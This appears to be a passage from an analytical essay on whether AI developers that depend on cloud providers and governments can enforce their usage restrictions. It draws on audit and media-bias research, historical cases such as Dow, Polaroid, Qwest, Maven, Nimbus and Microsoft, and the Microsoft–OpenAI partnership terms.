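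These results call for caution, partly because Reynolds and Francis did not have data on fees. They estimated each client's share from the logarithm of its sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. If an office has two clients, with sales of $1 billion and $10 million, their measure gives the larger 60% and the smaller 40%. A client can therefore score highly mainly because its office has few others. The going-concern result held up when they dropped the very smallest and largest offices, but it is still unclear what the measure captures. Francis also held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five. He sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission when it was considering whether to ban auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit, and told it that he had found no sign of fees causing leniency.

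Later work on office size is closer to what DeAngelo would predict. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* found that the leading firms' larger offices issued more going-concern reports than their smaller ones, and that the larger offices' clients showed less sign of managing their earnings, after allowing for each client's size relative to its office. The smaller offices, which would be hurt most by losing a client, were more lenient. They may also have had less expertise, which would produce the same pattern without any fear of losing business.

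### What changed in China

*Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* (Chen, Wu and Sun, 2010) covers a period in which the penalties for leniency changed. From 1995 to 2000, the more important a client was to an individual Chinese auditor, the less likely the auditor was to issue a modified opinion, which is an audit report that contains some reservation about the accounts. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes had given investors more protection, auditors were instead more likely to issue one to an important client. An analysis of regulators' penalties supported both findings.

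The early period is the best evidence in the audit research that dependence can make a company or professional less willing to refuse. The later period shows that this effect can disappear even while auditors still depend on their clients' fees. The paper concludes that the reforms led auditors to give more weight to the cost of a compromised audit than to the income from an important client, which means the reforms raised V until it exceeded p × L. However, China's economy and stock market were also changing over those years, and the paper has no comparison group of auditors unaffected by the reforms, so the reforms may not explain the whole change. The effect of client importance also differed between individual auditors and whole offices, so a study of offices could miss pressure on the person who signs the audit.

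A published opinion is also the part of an audit that investors and regulators can most easily check. In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi used a measure that outsiders don't see, the adjustments that auditors in China make to a company's accounts before publication. By this measure, audit quality was lower when a client was more important to the partner in charge. Important clients may have prepared better accounts and needed fewer corrections. But if the difference does reflect weaker auditing, an auditor could be strict in its public reports while making concessions in private.

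### Newspapers and car recalls

Newspapers face a similar conflict over advertisers, but without the lawsuits that threaten auditors. Readers want to know when a car maker recalls a model because of a safety defect, while the car maker would prefer less attention. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie and co-authors compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with the papers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car makers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

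This directly supports the last step of the argument, in which a company holds back without any visible dispute. An editor can leave out a recall story without the manufacturer asking. Any single omission looks like an ordinary decision about space, so the pattern only becomes visible when many recalls are compared.

The pattern could have another cause. For example, a paper with few reporters might cover fewer recalls and also rely more on regular advertisers. But differences in reader interest probably don't explain the pattern. Manufacturers presumably advertise most where they sell most, and readers there have more reason to want news of a defect, so newspapers that followed only their readers' interests should have given regular advertisers' recalls more space.

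An auditor who gives way to a client can be sued over a public report they signed, while a newspaper that leaves out a recall has broken no law and will rarely be caught. Fear of losing a customer appears to have influenced newspapers more than American auditors, and the change in China suggests that penalties are part of the reason. With only two industries to compare, other differences between them could matter as much.

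### Reputation and the partner's own losses

By DeAngelo's reasoning, a developer that gives way to one partner may lose everyone else's trust, so it may refuse that partner despite depending on it. But this risk discourages giving way only if other customers would find out and care enough to leave.

Larkspur's other customers bring in $6 billion a year, or $3 billion after costs at the same margin. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they learn of an exemption for the cloud provider, and that a tenth of them would then leave for a year. The expected cost of granting the exemption is 0.2 × 0.1 × $3 billion, or $60 million, far below the $450 million Larkspur expects to lose by refusing. Even if the other customers were certain to find out, 15% of their business would have to leave for a year to match that loss. Some customers may also prefer a supplier that does not interfere. Investors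 value an auditor's strictness with its clients, but many of a developer's customers want only a good model.

Another objection is that a break would also hurt the partner. Suppose the provider keeps 10 cents of every dollar of sales it makes for Larkspur. On $4 billion a year, it would lose $300 million in fees over the nine months. If the surveillance service would earn it only $100 million, the provider has little reason to end the relationship. Larkspur might then lower its estimate of the chance of a break from 0.3 to 0.05, cutting its expected loss to $75 million. Mutual dependence does make a developer freer to refuse in such a case.

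But the provider has cheaper ways to retaliate. It could steer a tenth of Larkspur's sales to a rival's model and collect a fee on them. This would cost Larkspur $150 million rather than $1.5 billion, but the provider would be much more likely to do it. If the chance is 0.6, the expected loss is $90 million, more than the expected loss from a complete break. Larkspur might also have trouble proving that the provider was retaliating. A provider that deals with many developers could accept a loss on one to discourage the others. However, Klein and colleagues regard the fear of losing future business as a major reason companies keep their promises, and a provider known for punishing developers might drive new ones elsewhere.

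Whether a developer can retaliate also depends on who controls the money. In *Hold-up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) predicted that fear of revenge would discourage people from exploiting a partner who had made an investment, but only if the investor also controlled what it earned. Their experiment supported this prediction. A developer that runs its own service and bills its own customers has this control. If the cloud provider hosts the model and collects the payments, the provider can withhold part of the proceeds during a dispute. Such experiments involve individuals, however, and corporate managers may be less inclined to take revenge that also hurts their company.

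### Companies that never wanted to refuse

A comparison of dependent and independent companies can show an effect of dependence where there is none. Imagine 100 developers, 40 of which object to surveillance and always refuse to support it. The other 60 never refuse. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 come to rely on a security agency for much of their business, and that companies comfortable with surveillance are more attracted to that work:

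| | Object to surveillance | Do not object | Share that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the agency | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Do not rely on it | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Dependence seems to cut refusals from 60% to 20%, although no developer has changed its mind. The agency could produce the same table by choosing suppliers it expects to cooperate. Past disputes could also produce it, if developers that refused the agency lost its business and so moved to the bottom row.

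Giving developers more partners to choose from should make them more willing to refuse if dependence changes their behaviour. But companies may merely choose partners that suit their existing policies, in which case a permissive developer would still permit surveillance even if it had ten alternative partners.

The audit and newspaper studies deal with this problem to different degrees. Reynolds and Francis allowed for each client's financial health, but they could not observe whether cautious clients preferred a certain kind of office. Beattie and co-authors measured advertising before each recall, so the recall coverage cannot have caused the advertising, although a long history of friendly coverage might have attracted it. The Chinese study's result is the hardest to explain by selection alone. If important clients had chosen lenient auditors, the relationship would probably not have reversed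 within a few years of the reforms, unless many of those clients had changed auditors at the same time.

### From auditors to AI developers

An AI developer is in some ways more exposed to pressure than the auditors that Reynolds and Francis studied. Auditors have to follow the law and professional standards on when to issue a warning, while a developer usually writes its own usage policy and may face no penalty for making an exception. In that respect it is more like a newspaper, or perhaps a Chinese auditor before the reforms. A developer may also be more dependent. The average client in the American study made up about 8% of the audit office's business, while the three big clouds together bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, so the study's result may not hold at that level of dependence.

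A developer also has a reason to keep its rules that newspapers lack, because it publishes its usage policy and customers, employees and reporters can notice if a rule disappears. If the research on Chinese auditors is a guide, a developer under pressure would leave the policy unchanged and make concessions where outsiders cannot see them, such as in a private contract or in how closely it investigates a partner. Hidden concessions would be particularly easy to make when the model runs on the partner's own machines.

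Unlike a government, the clients and advertisers in these studies could not punish a company by legal order. Klein and colleagues considered it painfully obvious that hold-up threatens private investment in countries whose governments break their commitments, but they offered this as a remark, not a finding. The studies also provide little evidence on how p changes when the partner can leave more easily because a rival is ready to accept its terms.

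Because there are so few AI developers, the most informative comparisons are within a single company. One is between how a developer treats the same partner before and after it comes to rely on it, as long as the developer's leaders and the partner's demands have stayed much the same. Another is between how it applies the same rule to different partners. If a developer closed a small customer's account for tracking people but let its cloud provider sell a nearly identical service, the developer's values could not explain the difference, and dependence would be the obvious candidate.

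## Earlier companies that served or refused a powerful customer

Companies had to decide how far to let governments use their products long before anyone sold an AI model. Company statements, court papers and leaked documents record six such decisions, some old and some recent, in enough detail to compare them. For each, we can ask what share of the company's sales was at stake, what else the government could do to the company, what restriction people wanted, and what the company did.

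### Dow Chemical and napalm

In 1965 the US Air Force wanted a new form of napalm made with the plastic polystyrene. Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns. Dow Chemical was a leading producer of polystyrene, so the government asked it to bid for a contract, and it did. As the Vietnam War went on, protesters demanded that Dow stop making napalm. They picketed its plants, boycotted its products and obstructed its job interviews on university campuses.

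Dow's president, H. D. Doan, wrote in the company's magazine in 1967 that napalm had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than 0.5% of Dow's sales and an even smaller share of its profits. He expected the percentage to fall by about half in 1967, and he put sales to all branches of government at less than 5% of the total. Doan had a reason to give low figures, because he wanted readers to believe that Dow wasn't making napalm for the money, but the figures are plausible for a company with more than 800 products. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the government more leverage than its purchases did, because it let the government require companies to accept military orders. Doan did not say that anyone had threatened Dow with this law, and Dow had bid for the work voluntarily.

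Dow's board reconsidered the company's napalm contract after the protests began and decided to continue. Doan made a strong case against restricting a government. He argued that the United States had a representative government, that its leaders were honestly trying to solve very hard problems, and that soldiers in the field needed napalm. He wrote that Dow would stop supporting the government if despots ever took over. On this view, a company that withheld napalm would be overruling elected officials and putting soldiers at risk.

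In the inequality V > p × L, Dow's potential loss from refusing (L) was therefore small, but the value it saw in refusing (V) was even smaller, close to zero or negative. The protests hadn't raised V much. Doan could detect no effect on sales, and Dow was holding more campus interviews than a year earlier, though he conceded that the company might have lost some future scientists.

According to EBSCO, other manufacturers stopped producing this kind of napalm in response to protests and bad publicity, while Dow continued until 1969. Dow then lost the contract, though it is unclear whether the protests were the reason, according to Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*. The manufacturers that stopped had supplied the same government during the same war, so the government's power alone can't explain why Dow kept going.

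### Polaroid in South Africa

Under apartheid, every black South African had to carry a passbook with a photograph, and the police used these passbooks to control where people lived and worked. Polaroid's cameras produced identity photographs within minutes, and an independent distributor, Frank and Hirsch, sold the cameras in South Africa. In October 1970 a group of employees in Massachusetts, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, began protesting these sales. They wanted Polaroid to leave the country completely and give the profits it had made there to African liberation movements, according to *What Is Ethical?* by Facing History and Ourselves.

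Polaroid already barred sales of its identification system to the South African government for the passbooks. About two weeks after the first rally, it announced an end to all sales that might serve apartheid directly or indirectly, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). It continued to sell to private companies, arguing that it could oppose apartheid better from inside the country. It fired Caroline Hunter, one of the movement's leaders, for organising a boycott.

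South Africa was a minor market for Polaroid. There is no reliable figure for the government's share of sales there, because Polaroid sold through a distributor. The government could have banned Polaroid's products but had no power over its business elsewhere. Customers at home may have been a greater threat. *Press Release from Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* (1972), published by Science for the People, claims that the campaigners' boycott cost Polaroid $15 million in sales within a year. The campaigners had an incentive to attribute the whole loss to the boycott, even if other factors contributed.

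The distributor also made the rule hard to enforce. Before the protests became public, a Polaroid executive wrote in a memo, quoted in Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, that there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" of the government using the company's ID-2 camera system for apartheid. The executive added that Polaroid had sold every ID-2 system in South Africa to the distributor, for resale to industrial users. But Polaroid's own statistics, cited by The Harvard Crimson, showed that its equipment took 20% of all passbook pictures in 1970. The memo and the statistics could both be accurate, since the memo covered only the ID-2, but Polaroid evidently knew little about where its products went.

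In 1977 a newspaper revealed that Polaroid's distributor, Frank and Hirsch, had been selling its film to the South African government for passbooks, in violation of Polaroid's policy. Polaroid broke with the distributor and ended its direct sales to South Africa, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. The University of Wisconsin Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa* reports that management denied having known about the breach, and calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave the country for political reasons. Whether or not the denial was true, for seven years Polaroid had not made sure that its distributor obeyed the restriction.

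### Qwest and the National Security Agency

In February 2001 Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, visited the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. He went to discuss Groundbreaker, a project to modernise the agency's computer systems. Agency officials also made a separate proposal, which Nacchio considered illegal and refused.

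The government blacked out the nature of the proposal in the court papers. According to CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*, Nacchio's lawyer later said that the government asked in 2001 for access to customers' phone records without a warrant or approval from the special surveillance court. The lawyer added that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had complied. Verizon and BellSouth publicly denied in 2006 giving the NSA such records in bulk, so we can't be sure that all four companies faced the same request and only Qwest refused.

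The business at stake was small compared with Qwest's revenue. CBS News reports that the project Nacchio went to discuss was worth $100 million, while the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* gives $200 million for the contract he says the government withdrew. Qwest had told investors to expect at least $21.3 billion in revenue for 2001, so even $200 million received in a single year would have been less than 1% of revenue.

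But Judge McConnell's appeal ruling (2008) in *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* shows why Qwest might have cared about small sums. Two Qwest analysts had warned that revenue could fall $900 million short of the public forecast. The $200 million would have covered more than a fifth of that shortfall. A company about to miss a target can therefore depend more on a customer than the customer's share of sales suggests. Qwest also needed permission from federal regulators to sell long-distance service in its home region, although nobody has shown that the NSA tried to influence them.

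In July 2001 the NSA gave the Groundbreaker contract to other companies. Nacchio's lawyers wanted to argue at his insider trading trial that the agency did this to punish Qwest and may have denied it other work too, according to court papers quoted by Harper's (2007). Nacchio had an interest in this claim, because prosecutors said he had sold $52 million of shares while hiding Qwest's financial trouble, and he wanted to show that he had expected lucrative secret contracts.

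The prosecutors answered that Qwest had benefited from the project, as one of more than a dozen suppliers to the alliance that won. That weakens the claim that the agency shut Qwest out but doesn't refute it, since a supplier to the winner may earn much less than it hoped for. A commentator's reading of the filings, emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), found it unclear whether Qwest had lost business because it refused. It also noted that the prosecutors did not dispute in their filing that the NSA had made a request Qwest considered illegal.

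No court in the case settled the retaliation claim. The trial judge did not allow Nacchio to argue it, and a jury convicted him on 19 counts. McConnell's court ordered a new trial for an unrelated reason but agreed that the classified evidence was irrelevant, because an executive may not trade on undisclosed bad news about a company even if he also knows undisclosed good news. In 2009 the appeals court upheld the conviction after all, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement by Acting U.S. Attorney David Gaouette* (2009).

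The evidence that Qwest refused is stronger than the evidence that it was punished for refusing. If its lawyers were right about the law, Qwest also had a financial reason to refuse, because customers could sue a company that handed over their records. Verizon and AT&T were facing several such lawsuits by 2007, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. This legal liability raised V in the inequality. Congress lowered V in 2008 by granting immunity to phone companies that had helped with government surveillance after the September 2001 attacks. A company that expects such protection has less reason to refuse the next request.

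### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google won a contract for it in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, an arrangement that helped keep Google's name out of the news. After journalists revealed the work in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter demanding that Google stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

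Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to internal emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), it was worth $15 million over 18 months. That is about $10 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of the $111 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2017.

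The same emails show that the sales team expected spending on the programme to grow to $250 million a year. The team described Maven as "directly related" to the military's move to cloud computing, apparently referring to a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up a security certification for Google's cloud, which one member of the team called priceless. The Pentagon could therefore have harmed Google's future sales much more than its current ones. But even the whole contract would have brought in only about $1 billion a year, roughly 1% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

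On 1 June 2018 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that, according to people who heard her, she said the backlash had been bad for the company. According to The Intercept (2018), Google would keep working on Maven until the contract was due to end in March 2019, and had not ruled out other military AI work. By letting the contract expire, Google avoided a breach and gave the Pentagon months to find a replacement.

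Google published its AI principles later that month. It promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. In October it withdrew from the competition for the $10 billion cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit these principles. Google also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may have had little chance of winning.

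Skilled AI engineers were scarce in 2018, so Google depended on its employees too, in Emerson's sense, and this gave them leverage. Google had to weigh losing some of them against losing a customer that provided very little of its revenue. One of the leaked emails also contained a warning about the damage to Google's image if the media accused it of secretly building AI weapons.

That leverage did not last. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that, according to a former employee who resigned over Maven, Google closed internal mailing lists and a social network that staff had used to organise. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite another staff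 protest. Comparing one company with itself over time would be most informative, and Google's case comes close, but too much else had changed. By then the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms, and Google's competitors had accepted them.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Even if one company had received the whole sum in a single year, it would have been less than 0.5% of Alphabet's 2021 revenue and a smaller share of Amazon's.

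The best evidence on the contract's terms comes from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. Reporters from +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained the documents and spoke to people familiar with the negotiations. According to The Wire, Israel inserted unusual controls because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza. The companies agreed to disregard their own terms of service, according to Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, another copy of the investigation. The Guardian reported that the companies could not suspend or limit the government's access even if the government broke their usage policies.

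A second term required the companies to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. According to The Jerusalem Post, they were to do this through a coded payment to Israel's finance ministry that revealed which country had asked for the data. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that Nimbus is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence, and that its customers must follow its terms of service. The claim about the terms of service is hard to reconcile with the leaked contract, but neither company has published the full text, which would settle the matter.

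If the leaked version is accurate, the companies gave up the restriction in the contract, before anyone tried to apply it. They could still refuse to serve an Israeli agency, but they would be breaking the contract and might owe damages as well as lose sales. The clause therefore raised L, the loss that follows a refusal. It also removed the option Google had used with Maven, letting the contract expire.

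Israel had a reasonable case for demanding these terms. A country that moves its ministries to foreign clouds depends on companies that answer to other governments, shareholders and staff. A petition in California or a court order in Europe could disrupt its public services, perhaps in wartime. Google had dropped Maven after employees petitioned against it. For Israel, the clause was protection against a provider that could demand policy changes once moving the data elsewhere had become expensive.

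Some Google employees protested against Nimbus, and in April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices. Google had given way to its staff over Maven, and the business at stake was again a tiny share of its revenue. The Nimbus contract may explain part of the difference in Google's response, along with the weaker position of tech workers and new attitudes among Google's leaders.

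### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft sold similar services to Israel's military on different terms, as its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Citing company documents, the Associated Press reported that a three-year contract with the defence ministry, which began in 2021, was worth $133 million. That is about $44 million a year, or less than 0.02% of the $282 billion in revenue that Microsoft reported for its 2025 financial year.

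*Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* (Abraham, 2024) linked all three companies to Israel's war in Gaza. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people there, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

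Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. He said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A cloud provider can therefore learn something about a customer's conduct from the amount and location of its stored data and from its correspondence, although Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it what to look for.

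The restriction was narrow, since Microsoft continued to protect Israel's computer systems from attack and other parts of the military kept their services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to move to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost time and money, but the refusal did not end the surveillance. According to the leaked account, Amazon's contract with Israel barred it from a similar refusal.

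The two contracts are about as close to a controlled comparison as these cases offer, because the customer was the same state, the services were similar, and the revenue was tiny for all three companies. All three also employ many people in Israel, which gave the government some power over them beyond its purchases. Microsoft is the only one known to have cut off an intelligence unit for breaking its terms, or to have kept the right to do so.

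We still can't conclude that the contract caused the refusal. Microsoft was responding to a specific exposé about phone calls stored in Europe, where privacy law is strict, and to protests by its own staff. Google and Amazon may never have faced an equally detailed accusation about a particular unit. The companies may also have differed in their willingness to give up the right to refuse, even before their contract terms differed. Microsoft bid for Nimbus too, and the Guardian's sources said its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If that is right, the selection process favoured companies that were willing to give up that right. The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that Microsoft could enforce its rule without breaking its agreement, while Google and Amazon probably could not.

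### What the six cases have in common

The sums in the table are upper estimates where sources disagree. The percentages for Maven, Nimbus and Microsoft are reported contract values as a share of each company's total revenue.

| Company and customer | Sales at stake | What else the customer could do | Restriction sought | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, US military | Under 0.5% | Withdraw other orders, under 5% of sales in all; compel production | Stop making napalm | Supplied it until it lost the contract in 1969 |
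| Polaroid, South Africa | Small, exact share unknown | Ban its products from the country | End all business in South Africa | Barred government sales in 1970, left in 1977 |
| Qwest, NSA | Under 1% | Deny other government work | Refuse a request it thought illegal | Refused; retaliation alleged but unproven |
| Google, Pentagon (Maven) | About 0.01%, with hopes of 0.2% | Exclude it from a $10 billion cloud contract | End the drone work | Finished the contract, did not renew |
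| Google and Amazon, Israel (Nimbus) | Under 0.5% | Sue for breach of contract | Limit or end the services | Reportedly signed away the right to restrict use |
| Microsoft, Israeli defence ministry | Under 0.02% | Cancel other contracts | Stop mass surveillance on its cloud | Disabled some services for one unit |

In every case where we can estimate the sales at stake, they were less than 1% of the company's total, yet only some of the companies refused. Dow is the clearest example of a company that could easily have afforded to refuse but chose to supply. Low dependence removes one reason for giving way, but it is not enough to make a company restrict its partner, because the company's leaders still need a reason to refuse.

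Qwest refused because of the law, and Google because of the reaction from employees and the public. Public pressure alone wasn't enough, since Dow endured years of it. Dow's leaders believed in the war effort and saw no damage to sales, while Google's leaders thought the backlash was already hurting the company.

Several of the refusals were also partial. Polaroid continued to sell to private buyers for seven years, Google worked on Maven until the contract ended, and Microsoft disabled some services for a single unit. A company that refuses only partially keeps most of its business with the partner and gives the partner less reason to retaliate. That makes refusal easier, but counting refusals would exaggerate how much these companies restricted their customers.

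None of the six companies relied on the customer for a large part of its current sales, so these cases can't show how a company behaves when it depends on a partner as heavily as Anthropic depends on its cloud providers. Qwest was the closest to being under financial strain, and it refused, but a single case with a disputed aftermath is weak evidence.

Famous cases are also not a representative sample. We know about Dow and Polaroid because people protested, about Qwest because prosecutors charged its chief executive with a crime, and about the Nimbus terms because someone leaked them. The list omits companies that quietly accepted a government's demands or declined to bid. Four of the six companies or pairs of companies refused something, but we can't infer from this how often companies refuse in general.

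## When the partner is the cloud provider

Anthropic's registration statement describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", Hindustan Times reports. Each role gives a provider a different reason to resist a usage restriction. A distributor wants as few limits as possible on who may buy the model. An investor wants sales to grow, although it also loses money if a scandal damages the developer. A competitor would like to know how the developer built the model. The providers also supply Anthropic's computing, so they can threaten to withhold it if they don't get what they want.

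*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces supply relationships in the AI industry through more than 13,000 public documents. It points out that one company often holds several roles at once, and that those who control scarce resources such as computing can set prices and indirectly control risks further down the chain. Its data exclude private deals, in which a developer and its cloud provider would usually settle what the provider may do.

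Suppose the cloud provider that runs Larkspur's model also resells it. Larkspur might want to decide when the provider can release a new version, so that nobody gets it before safety tests are finished. It might want to keep surveillance companies from buying the model through the provider's marketplace, and to apply its own usage policy to everyone who does buy there. It might also forbid the provider from retraining the model or using its answers to build a rival.

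### What the providers obtained

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent internal documents and answers through September 2024, and FTC staff combined these with public information. The staff removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without saying which. They were studying competition, and most of what they found affects usage restrictions only indirectly.

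At least one provider's executives could advise the developer, and at least one provider had a right to advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that providers had used such rights to varying degrees. Advance notice lets a provider object to a planned restriction before the developer announces it. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

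Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider under their agreement. Other agreements required parity, so the provider's customers had to get the same treatment as customers elsewhere. At least one developer could not release a model on its own service before the provider had it, or keep a better version for its direct customers. In an internal document, one provider listed the kinds of parity it had sought, including parity on prices, features and terms of service. A developer that had agreed to parity on terms of service might have had trouble imposing a stricter usage policy on the provider's customers than on its own.

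The spending commitments were as large as the investments they came with. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years around the time that Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. It promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which had reportedly invested $2.55 billion. One provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. These sums are much smaller than Anthropic's commitments in 2026, but they show that the developers were tied to their investors' cloud services from early on.

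The staff's findings on intellectual property come closest to describing a usage restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid ordinary customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Yet at least one provider had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In the first case, the developer appears to have waived its standard rule for a partner, which is consistent with dependence. But the provider had also paid for its access with capital and cheap computing, so the developer may have sold the exemption at a price it thought fair, as it might have to any customer that offered enough.

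### Microsoft and OpenAI before 2025

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It built OpenAI a supercomputer that Microsoft said was among the five largest publicly known in the world. When the companies extended the partnership in January 2023, they announced that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would run all of OpenAI's research, products and application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the models. Microsoft's investment reached $13.75 billion by late 2024. In return, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's profits, the right to sell its models and broad rights to its technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself.

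The one large exception was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI spoke of licensing only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this as possible leverage over Microsoft.

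OpenAI got the clause even though it badly needed computing power. It had not yet signed with Microsoft, so it could still have gone to another cloud provider, and AGI must have seemed too distant for the exception to matter much to Microsoft. The clause stayed in force for six years but was never tested, because OpenAI never declared AGI. A restriction that a provider accepts easily when it seems hypothetical may become much harder to keep as it gets closer to taking effect.

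### The Bing test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

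The restriction therefore failed, at least for the test. Microsoft had the model and the machines, and could go ahead without asking. The board apparently did not know about the test and so could not refuse it, which means dependence doesn't directly explain the breach. Dependence more plausibly explains what happened afterwards. OpenAI was about to extend its partnership with the company that supplied all its computing, and had little to gain from a quarrel over a small test.

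OpenAI may have had other reasons not to pursue the matter. It had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was eager to get its technology into use, and the trial had caused no known serious harm. Microsoft also sat on the board that was supposed to restrain it. A joint board can give a developer information it would otherwise lack, but the developer may not be able to count on the board to act against a member.

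### Whose policy binds a reseller's customers

If a customer buys Larkspur's model from a cloud provider, the customer's contract is with the provider, so Larkspur's usage policy binds the customer only if the provider includes it in the terms of sale.

Cloud providers differ in whose usage rules they apply to customers who use a developer's model. Amazon has customers of its Bedrock service accept the licence of the developer whose model they use, so Anthropic's usage policy applies to those who choose Claude. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service under Microsoft's own terms. FTC staff quote Microsoft advertising its content filtering as an advantage of the service. A provider's rules may be stricter than the developer's on some subjects and looser on others, but under Microsoft's arrangement the developer has no direct say in them.

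Suppose a police force buys Larkspur's model through the provider and uses it to follow people without their consent. If the provider's terms allow any lawful surveillance, nobody has broken a rule. If the provider has passed on Larkspur's policy, the police force is in breach, but Larkspur may have no account to close and would then have to ask the provider to act. Larkspur could easily afford to lose one police force as a customer, but because the provider resold the model, the dispute is with a partner Larkspur may not be able to do without.

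OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, but in June 2023 Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to US government agencies through Azure. Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon office that distributes research planned to experiment with them. In April 2024 the Intercept reported that Microsoft had also suggested military uses for OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon in October 2023, including making pictures to train battle management systems. OpenAI said it had played no part in this, and Microsoft said the Pentagon had not begun using the image generator that way. According to the Intercept, any use through a Microsoft contract would have come under Microsoft's policies.

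OpenAI's ban on military use didn't stop a military customer from getting its models, and Microsoft didn't have to break the ban to supply them. Dependence may explain why OpenAI had agreed to let Microsoft sell its models on Microsoft's own terms, since OpenAI needed money and computers at the time. But OpenAI may simply not have cared enough about the ban to press Microsoft on it. It removed the general ban from its own policy in January 2024 and accepted a Pentagon agreement the following year.

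The contract with Microsoft also limited how OpenAI could serve such customers. OpenAI gained the right to offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud only in October 2025. Exclusivity can therefore affect whose policy applies, because a buyer that wants the model through a cloud provider has only one reseller.

### How the AGI clause disappeared

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, as it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2026) announced further changes on 27 April 2026. At the same time, OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of its research secrets, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

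| Subject | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, but an independent panel must confirm it | No longer matters for Microsoft's rights or payments |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Ended at AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
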